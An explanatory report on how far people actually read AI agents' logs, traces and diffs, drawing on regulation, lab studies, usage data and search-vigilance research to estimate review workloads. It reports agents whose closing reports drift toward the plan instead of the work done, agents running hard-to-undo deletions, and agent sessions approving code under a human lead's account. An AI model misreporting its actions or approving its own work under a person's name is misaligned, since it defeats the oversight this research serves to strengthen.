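- In 2024, Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million. An employee had stolen the data of 12,517 patients in 2013, and the hospital found out two years later, from the police.
- In 2025, BayCare, another Florida health group, paid $800,000 after a stranger contacted a patient and turned out to have pictures of her medical records. The login belonged to a former member of staff at a doctor's practice, much as in the Memorial case.

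HHS alleged other failings in each of these settlements, so nobody can say how much a hospital would pay for unread logs alone. The settlements also can't show how many hospitals review their logs, because HHS investigated only where something had gone wrong.

The cases do show that a vague duty can be hard to enforce. Under PCI DSS, a company that skips a week of log review has plainly broken the rule. Under HIPAA, HHS has to argue that a hospital's review was not "regular", which is easy if the hospital did nothing for a year and much harder if it glanced at a report each quarter. A flexible rule may suit organisations that take it seriously, but it requires very little of the others until data leaks.

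### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. These rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that removes duplicates from a customer database, so they would not help the father and son whose records such an agent merged.

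The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, notice anomalies and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
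| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the instructions for use, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

None of the four sets an interval for reading the logs or explicitly requires deployers to read them. The closest requirement is the deployer's duty to monitor. Article 12 requires the logs to capture events relevant to this monitoring, and Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs, so the lawmakers evidently expected someone to look at them.

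How often a deployer must read the log would depend largely on the provider's instructions. If they require a weekly check, the deployer has to do it. If they don't mention log review, a company could plausibly claim to monitor its recruitment system by watching the results and dealing with complaints. A provider that wants its customers to read the logs should put a schedule in the instructions, although it may have little commercial reason to give them more work.

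The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The log must identify who checked the match, and few rules require such a record of the reviewer. However, these people check the system's results rather than its logs, and recording their names does not show how carefully they looked.

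Under the original Act, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Older summaries may be out of date, so a company should check the date for its system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

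### A draft log format for agents

The Act does not specify a format for an agent's log entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. The task force has not endorsed it, and no company has to follow it. This first version dates from March 2026 and was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless a newer one replaced it. The draft is a useful example of what a designer of agent logs thinks about, but it is not a reliable guide to the Act. It attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12, when the rule is in Articles 19 and 26.

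Each record has eleven required fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action and the outcome. Much of the design deals with tampering. Every record contains a hash of the previous record, a short code computed from that record's contents. If somebody alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, and a program can find the mismatch. An attacker could recalculate all the later hashes, so Sharif also provides for digital signatures and recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system.

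For a high-risk system, software must alert the operator to a break in this chain within an hour. The draft has no similar deadline for noticing that the agent did something wrong. An optional field can record that a person overrode the agent, and why. But no field, compulsory or optional, covers later review, so a log would look the same whether or not anyone had read it.

The privacy rules would make the reviewer's job harder still. Sharif forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log, and the details of each tool call appear only as a hash. For the bad merge, a reviewer would see that the agent used the merge tool at 02:14 and that it succeeded, but would see a 64-character hash in place of the two customers. A hash can confirm that a copy of the details is genuine, but nobody can recover the details from it. Companies may keep the raw data in a separate system, linked to the log by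 a record number. The reviewer would need access to both systems, and the company would have to have kept the raw data.

Sharif lists the parts of PCI DSS that the format helps a company meet. They cover recording events, capturing the right details, protecting the log and keeping it long enough, but not reviewing it.

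## Whether people read the records their agents leave

Researchers have studied whether people read agents' records by interviewing people who use agents, testing programmers in a laboratory, and counting the reviews that software teams leave on agents' work. Nearly all of this evidence concerns coding agents, the most common kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts software engineering at nearly half of the tool calls that its customers' agents make.

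Besides the trace and the closing report, programmers have a third record of a coding agent's work, the diff, which compares the project's files line by line before and after the changes. It serves as a change record with old and new values, and programmers were reading diffs of each other's work long before agents existed. A programmer who ignores the trace may therefore still have read a full account of what changed in the code.

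The diff shows changes to files but not the other things an agent can do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 355,942 tool calls and found that 1,148 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is 0.3% of the calls, but about one for every five sessions. If the folder was outside the project, the diff would not show the deletion.

### What developers say they read

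The most detailed interviews come from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each, asking what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

Most users rarely watched the agent while it worked. They did not look for its reasoning, and the few who opened the reasoning or the action log only glanced at it. They were more likely to suspect a problem because the agent was taking unusually long. Some put a lot of work into planning the task with the agent beforehand, and they talked about checking the finished result more than any other part of oversight.

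How closely developers checked the code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many used shortcuts, such as reading the test results instead of the code, or skimming the agent's summary for anything odd. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it.

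The last two shortcuts look risky given what Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured. The closing reports in their sessions referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the report and asked what kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Someone who compares the report with the plan is therefore least likely to notice a departure when it is large.

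A developer can also read everything and still be unable to judge it. One of the 17 had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said every line of the code "looked legit". In terms of the five stages an entry has to get through, the code was opened but probably not understood.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, and all of them were describing their own diligence, which people tend to overstate. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why so few watched their agents work, since small tasks finish quickly and are easy to check afterwards. That explanation may apply less now that people give agents longer tasks.

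However, Yan, Lei and colleagues heard much the same from 12 experienced users more than a year later (*From Watching to Steering*, 2026). Most reviewed the agent's work after it finished, and some watched the steps when a task was risky or ambiguous. The users also doubted the agents' own summaries and wanted evidence of what the agent had done. Yan and colleagues were designing a tool that displays traces, so they had reason to listen for complaints about the existing ones. The two studies agree on the pattern, but 29 people are too few to show how common it is.

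Some people have stopped reading the code as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes another OpenAI researcher as saying that people there now ask a second copy of the model to read what the first wrote, and that one or two model generations earlier they still read it themselves. OpenAI has unusually strong agents, so these two remarks may be early examples of a wider habit or may reflect only the habits of that company.

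### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people miss, which interviews can't show. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. The agent wrote one function per task. The programmer could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or ask the agent about it, and could hand it in once it passed a set of automatic checks.

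The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. One function, for example, was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. A programmer could find this by reading the code or by trying a charge with an equal refund, which should come to zero. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

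The programmers resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, and missed the other 43. In 34 (79%) of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Carelessness explains only some of the misses, because nearly everyone did some checking of their own:

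| How far the programmer got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases the programmer did only generic extra checking, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. A manager who measured oversight by whether people had done some checking would have scored this group at 92%. Time spent was a better guide, with programmers averaging 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time was presumably spent on the fixes.

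In the study, programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. This suggests, but does not establish, that a single success is enough to make people inattentive again.

The numbers are too small for that. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if they had come from 11 different people, one success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 41%. The 9.1% is also oddly low. Programmers who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved about 39%. If the failure had made people alert and the alertness had then worn off, the six should have returned to roughly 39% instead of falling to a quarter of that. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after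 they adjusted for task difficulty, but they too call the result suggestive.

The improvement between the two halves of the experiment is based on more data. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but more of their checks tested something that mattered, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group went without the feedback.

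The 39% would not carry over to an office. The share of defects resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The programmers were probably more watchful than usual, because they wore glasses that recorded where they looked and two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty. On the other hand, their mistakes had no consequences, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

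### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's autonomy study has far more data but far less detail about each person. It draws on use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users can switch this off and have every action approved automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions.

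More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions of experience. A turn here is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

These figures may mean that people look less as they come to trust the agent, since auto-approval doubles and even experienced users step in on only about one turn in ten. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when needed. Approving a step does not prove that the user read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who see many approval prompts stop paying close attention to them, and a user who was already approving without looking loses little scrutiny by switching to auto-approval.

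The interruptions are weaker evidence of attention than they appear. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires having read something. But 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading anything. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is watching.

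The people at 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have worked differently from the beginning. Neither measure covers what happens after the agent stops, so users who approve everything in advance look the same in these data whether or not they then study the diff.

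If scrutiny becomes better aimed with experience, experienced users should miss fewer important errors. Anthropic did not measure this, but the laboratory experiment suggests they may not. Programmers used to handing work to agents were no better at finding silent defects than those who were not, though with only 36 participants the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. Knowing the subject does seem to have helped. Programmers who knew Python well resolved 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but there were only seven experts and six beginners.

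Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they checked high-value work and let low-stakes work through. This is sensible if they can tell which is which, but merging two duplicate customer records would look like low-stakes work to most people.

### Twice the code at one company

The best long-run evidence comes from a medium-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

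| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the fall from 39% to 21% is not a direct measure of reading. But reviewers would have needed twice the reading time to keep up their old standard.

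Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If half-read code were breaking things on a large scale, some of the damage should have appeared in these figures. He and colleagues take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

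The number of reverts reflects errors that people caught late, not all the errors that reviewers missed. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Errors that nobody has caught aren't counted, and people may catch fewer if they look less.

A flat revert rate can't rule out that code is getting worse. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 4% of them are faulty, and people notice and undo half of the faulty ones. That gives 20 reverts, or 2% of changes, and leaves 20 faults in place. Later it makes 2,000 changes a month, 8% are faulty, and people notice and undo only a quarter of those. That gives 40 reverts, still 2%, but leaves 120 faults. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that this company's code got worse in this way.

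Many software faults at the company in He and colleagues' study would have come to light even if no reviewer had looked, because programs crash and customers complain. But a database keeps running normally after two customers' records are wrongly merged. Reverts would therefore be a much poorer measure there, and because HubSpot's merges can't be undone, the number of reverts would be zero whatever happened.

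### Reviews of agents' changes elsewhere

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Each project had at least 100 stars, the site's version of a bookmark. They found no review on 61% of the pull requests. AI tools wrote many of the reviews on the rest, and people took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

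Much of that result reflects which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and humans' changes within the same projects. By their counts, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failure, compared with 2% of those on humans' changes. Even where no review is recorded, the person who gave the agent its task may have read the diff and merged it without commenting.

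When people do review AI-written code, they often seem to put more effort into it than into other code. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from the first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted AI-written changes less at first. So reviewers' lack of time may be a bigger problem than a lack of suspicion.

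Reviews are also getting harder to count because agents now do some of the approving. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that required someone other than a change's author to approve it. In 88 of 360 such approvals, an agent session approved an engineer's work through the lead's account, so the approval appeared in the records under a human's name.

### How agent records differ from security logs

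All of this evidence is less bleak than Verizon's breach files, in which victims almost never found the intruder through their logs. Part of the reason may be that it is easier to get people to read an agent's record than a security log. The two differ in at least five ways, though not all of them make people more likely to read the agent's record.

Security logs are often too long to read by hand. The coding sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data averaged about 65 tool calls, which a person could read in one sitting, and the diff is often shorter. Reading the customer database's 300 changes would be tedious but possible. People are therefore more likely to read agent records than security logs, as long as one person is checking one agent's job. That advantage disappears when the same person has a dozen agents running. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans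 Out of the Loop* that the full stream of plans, reasoning and tool calls already arrives faster than users can meaningfully review it.

**Delay.** Security logs accumulate with no natural moment to open them, whereas the person who gave an agent a job usually comes back after it finishes to see what it did. In software, a pull request also lets someone read the changes before they take effect. Even when the changes are already live, the harm may still be some way off, as it is for the merged customers. This timing makes agent records more likely to be read than security logs. Scheduled jobs are an exception, because nobody is waiting for the agent to finish and its record can pile up much as a security log does.

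**The reader's stake in the result.** An analyst who reads a quiet day's log finds nothing to report. Someone who asked an agent for a working program wants it to work and may have to explain it to colleagues, so they have a strong reason to check for anything that would spoil the result. But they also want the job finished, and every problem they find delays it. Mitchell and colleagues describe users as having to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The company that set out to double its output counted merged pull requests towards its target, but not careful questions about them.

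The reader also has the least stake when the harm falls on somebody else. The administrator got the tidy database they wanted, but the son will miss his renewal. This difference therefore helps with errors that would harm the reader and does little for other errors.

**Knowledge of what was intended** is probably the agent record's greatest advantage. A security analyst looking at an unfamiliar login has to guess what the user was trying to do, but the person who instructed an agent knows what was supposed to happen and can compare the record with that. The advantage is smaller when a colleague who never saw the instructions reviews the record, or when the work is in a field the reviewer doesn't know, like the developer's feature in Go.

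Reviewers can miss errors even when they know the full task. The programmers in the experiment could reopen the complete requirements at any time but still missed most of the silent defects, largely because they did not turn the requirements into a test that could fail. The administrator knows that the agent was supposed to merge duplicates, but to catch the error, they also have to ask how two different records could look like duplicates.

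**Habituation after repeated success.** Agent users get used to seeing good work, which is a more persuasive reason to stop checking than the meaningless entries that log reviewers get used to. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked a system's work at first, then left it alone once it was clearly doing a good job. Another hardly looked at what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working.

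This is reasonable up to a point. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, each hour of checking finds less, and a person may have better uses for the hour. But users can only learn from the mistakes they notice. A mistake they miss looks like a success, so it raises their trust when it should lower it, and makes them less likely to read the records. This problem gets worse as agents improve, because the obvious failures that used to put people on their guard become rarer. The administrator who missed the merge will remember that night as 300 changes without a problem, and will see a little less reason to open the log next time.

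## Working out how much can be read and what must be

A hypothetical company has agents that make 12,000 changes a day to customer records, documents, emails and settings. One change in 2,000, or six a day, is harmful, and reading one change carefully takes 30 seconds. Reading every change would take 100 hours a day. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 720 changes, so the company would need 17 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or time spent following up.

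Thirty seconds is enough to check a dialling code but much too little to check a piece of program code. The programmers who resolved silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent nearly 11 minutes on each task. At that pace the company would need 2,160 hours a day, so the estimate of 100 hours is fairly low.

### Ways to shrink the load

The company could group the changes by task. A reviewer spends part of each 30-second look finding out what the agent was supposed to do, and with grouping would do that only once per task. Suppose the changes come from 400 tasks of 30 changes each. If reading a task's instructions takes two minutes and checking each change then takes ten seconds, the instructions take about 13 hours and the changes about 33, for a total of about 47 hours.

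Some reviews can be shortened further. If the agent replaced the same misspelt town in all 30 records, the reviewer can check just the rule and a couple of examples. Merges can't be reviewed this way because each pair of customers needs its own judgment, so a reviewer who approves "30 duplicates removed" as one item hasn't reviewed the merges.

Leaving out changes that the company can undo would seem to save much more time, but estimates of how many changes would remain vary enormously. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The same share of 12,000 changes is 96, which would take 48 minutes to read. But the sample includes calls that only looked something up. If a quarter of the calls changed anything, including all the irreversible ones, the share rises to 3.2%, or 384 changes, which would take just over three hours. Claude classified each call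 separately, so the 0.8% also doesn't account for the combined effect of a series of calls.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded tools instead of calls. They rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-step scale from R0 (read-only) to R4 (hardest to recover from). Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 (57%) were in R4. The company's changes probably don't follow the same pattern, since an agent may use one tool all day and another once a year, but if they did, about 6,800 a day would need reading, which would take 57 hours. Reading only what can't be undone could take the company under an hour a day or more than 50, and it won't know which until it has counted its own changes.

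The policy also leaves most harmful changes unread. If harmful changes are spread evenly, about one every three weeks will be among the 96 irreversible changes, and nearly all the others will go unread.

The company also can't work out its reading load from its agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to predict, so people spent less time reviewing work that was fine. In the 100-hour example, a gap of that size would amount to nearly ten hours of review a day.

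### Why more reviewers don't simply solve it

One objection to hiring 17 reviewers is that agents' output can grow faster than the staff who check it, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it covers.

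Even a company that could afford the reviewers would have trouble keeping them attentive, because each would come across a harmful change only about once every three working days. Hiring more people would not increase the share of harmful changes among those they read.

Psychologists have studied this by asking people to look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching displays a little like baggage X-rays missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

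Two other studies used searches outside the laboratory. According to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how many cancers expert mammographers missed in the clinic, where cancer is rare, with how many of the same cancers they missed in a setting where it was common. Mitroff and Biggs used about 200 million searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science reports their results in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

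| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% (target in 50% of displays) | 30% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (50%) | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (50%) | 10% (2%) |
| Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe | 12% (high-prevalence setting) | 30% (clinic) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | 8% (items shown over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15%) |

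The company's harmful changes make up 0.05% of the total, so the last row is the closest match for rarity. In 100 hours of reading, reviewers would find fewer than two of the six if they missed 73% of them, and about four if they missed 30%. The game is a poor guide to the exact figure, since its players had nothing at stake and may have been slow to recognise items they had hardly ever seen.

Fleck and Mitroff's result is the best reason to doubt that rarity matters so much for log review. Most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct themselves, which suggests they had seen the target and pressed the wrong key out of habit. They answered in under three seconds on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image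 Reading* reports no effect either, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. A 30-second look at a change is closer to reading an X-ray than to the three-second task.

But the mammographers were also experts, and they missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes airport screeners and drivers as prone to the effect too. On balance, a company should expect reviewers to miss some harmful changes because such changes are rare, but it should not rely on any particular percentage.

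People may miss rare targets partly because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and repeatedly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. People who searched for rare targets seemed to let their minds wander more, and those whose minds wandered more missed more targets. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the misses so well that rarity added little to the explanation. Dewis and colleagues don't believe mind wandering explains everything, because that would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier work.

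Attention also declines with time on a task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. A log entry stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the decline may be milder for log reviewers, though it could still matter over six hours of reading.

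Reliable agents also make it easy for reviewers to become complacent. On about 70% of days, none of the 720 changes a reviewer reads would be harmful, so even a perfect reviewer would usually find nothing. He and colleagues cite a warning from automation research that people slide into misusing automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

A second reader might catch what the first one missed. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues showed people each display twice, at different points in a long session (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024). People mostly didn't miss the same targets both times, so the difficulty of certain displays doesn't explain most of the misses. The overlap in misses was only 20–30% of the way from chance to complete repetition.

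Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the harmful changes. If their misses were independent, 9% of those changes would get past both. With the overlap that Wolfe and colleagues found, about 14% would. The company would then find about five of its six harmful changes instead of four, and would spend another 100 hours a day on review.

Even that may be optimistic. Wolfe and colleagues tested the same person twice, on letters that anyone can recognise once they notice them. Two reviewers looking at the merged father and son would both see the same name and employer, and both would probably let the merge through. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier set of experiments, neither having two people search together nor forcing searchers to slow down helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those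 also produced more false alarms.

### Sorting the changes

Nobody can read every record well, so the company has to choose which ones to read. It can rank each kind of change by whether anyone can reverse it, how many people or systems it affects, and how soon people would notice the harm without a review.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for reversing a change completely: the earlier state is fully recorded, someone can restore it without another person's permission or help, and no outsider has already seen the change or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first condition. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends judging an undo by its consequences, because cancelling a command doesn't remove data that somebody has already copied.

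Broad categories can mislead. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of agent action and lists updates to a customer database as reversible. That holds for a corrected phone number but not for a merge in HubSpot. First gradings may also overstate how recoverable actions are. When Sufi went back over 148 of the tools with an AI's help, he agreed with the original grade for 75, chose a less recoverable one for 67 and a more recoverable one for six.

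It is tempting to combine reversibility and reach into one score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for agents that repair servers:

score = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach among the candidate actions) × (1 − reversibility)

An action's score depends on its reach and its reversibility, which runs from 0 to 1, and a person reviews any action that scores below 0.6. Restarting a server has a reversibility of 0.1. A restart with the largest reach scores 0.1 and needs review, while one with a tenth of that reach scores 0.91 and goes ahead.

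The formula may suit server faults, where an outage matters more the further it spreads. But the merge of the father and son would pass without a closer look. It can't be undone, so its reversibility is 0, but it touches only two customers. If the largest action under consideration touches 2,000, the merge scores 0.999. The score also leaves out how long an error can stay hidden. A company is better off keeping the three rankings separate and looking more closely at any change that does badly on at least one of them.

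Each class of change then needs a reader, a deadline and a default. The reader should be someone who would recognise the error, which for the merge means a salesperson who knows the account. The deadline has to fall before the harm happens and while the change can still be undone. The default is what happens if nobody has looked by the deadline. Every review queue has a default, and where nobody has chosen it, the change usually stands.

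Here is how six changes might come out:

| Change | Can the company undo it? | Reach | When harm would show | Reader and deadline | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a private draft | Yes, from the version history | One colleague | When the colleague next opens it | No routine reader | The edit stands |
| Deleted a database table | Partly, from last night's backup | Everyone who uses the table | In minutes, or at the end of the quarter if only one report uses it | Database administrator, before deletion | The table stays |
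| Emailed a customer about a complaint | No | One outsider | When the customer replies, if ever | Whoever handles the account, before sending | The email stays in drafts |
| Gave a contractor access to the payroll folder | The access, yes; copied files, no | All staff | Perhaps never | Payroll manager, before access starts | The request lapses |
| Merged two customers | No | Two customers | At the next renewal or sales call | Salesperson for the account, before the merge | The records stay separate |
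| Changed a price in the online shop | The price, yes; completed orders, only with refunds or apologies | Every buyer | Quickly if too high, slowly if too low | Product manager, within an hour | The old price returns |

The permission is the easiest of these to misjudge. An administrator can withdraw it in seconds, but the contractor may have downloaded the payroll by then, and nothing on the company's side would look broken. A change's class also depends on its details. An appointment reminder sent from a fixed template is also an email to a customer, but it hardly needs to be read.

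Sometimes the company can make a change safer instead of reading it sooner. If it saves both customers' full records before every merge, a clerk can rebuild the son's record afterwards. The salesperson could then check the merge at any time before anyone next contacts either customer, and the agent would not have to wait for an answer at two in the morning. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the change runs. If the copy fails, the stricter class applies again.

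After sorting, the 12,000 changes might divide like this:

| Class | Changes a day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Read before the change takes effect | 240 | 2 hours |
| Reversible, but harm would stay hidden: read before the deadline | 2,160 | 18 hours |
| No routine reader | 9,600 | None |

That is 20 hours instead of 100, or four reviewers instead of 17. Exception flags or random samples could reduce the 18 hours further. But if the harmful changes are spread evenly, nearly five of the six fall into the class that nobody reads, so the company needs a good reason not to review it.

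### When records can go unread

The case for leaving most records unread is that two of the three uses of an audit trail, reconstruction and deterrence, don't depend on routine reading. Reading every entry also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Dissanayake and colleagues, who found many problems with people's oversight, say that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation". Anthropic opposes rules that make people approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety, but it sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion.

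At $40 an hour, reading all 12,000 changes costs $4,000 a day. That is about $670 for each harmful change caught if the reviewers catch all six, and about $950 if they miss 30%. Reading everything pays only if catching a harmful change early saves more than that on average, which it plainly doesn't for a spoilt draft or a wrong dialling code. But the average can hide large differences between changes. Five of the day's harmful changes might cost $20 each to put right and the sixth $50,000, so the changes have to be sorted first.

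For a given class of change, the argument holds if somebody will notice the harm during ordinary work, know whom to tell, and tell them while the company can still repair it cheaply. The log must also be complete enough to repair from and still exist when the complaint arrives. The edited draft easily meets these conditions, but the merging of customer records does not, because the son may not know why his renewal notice never came.

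Deterrence gives weaker support because it does not prevent an agent's honest mistakes. With employees, the surest way to maintain deterrence is to carry out a real check occasionally.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so oversight has to happen while the agent is working. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on errors showing up in the results. It is strongest for errors that leave a normal-looking result, and changes that could contain such errors shouldn't be in the unread class anyway. It matters little for the draft, since the colleague will read the text before using it.

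A bigger worry is that changes become harder to reverse over time. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy also wiped out edits that someone else had made since. Merging the two versions kept the later edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. An error that takes a minute to undo at first may take an afternoon a month later, once other people and agents have built on it. The company should therefore judge the unread class by how quickly people report its errors, and move a kind of change out of it when the reports come too late.

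He and colleagues advise software companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The same advice would suit the company with 12,000 changes. A written list of unread classes, with a name against each, at least lets a manager distinguish the records the company has chosen not to read from those people have stopped reading.

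## Flagging exceptions for review

After sorting its changes, the company with 12,000 changes a day still had 18 hours of daily reading, for reversible changes whose harm would stay hidden. Exception flags can reduce that reading. The idea of having software pick out unusual records goes back at least to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. for a customer with several large computers.

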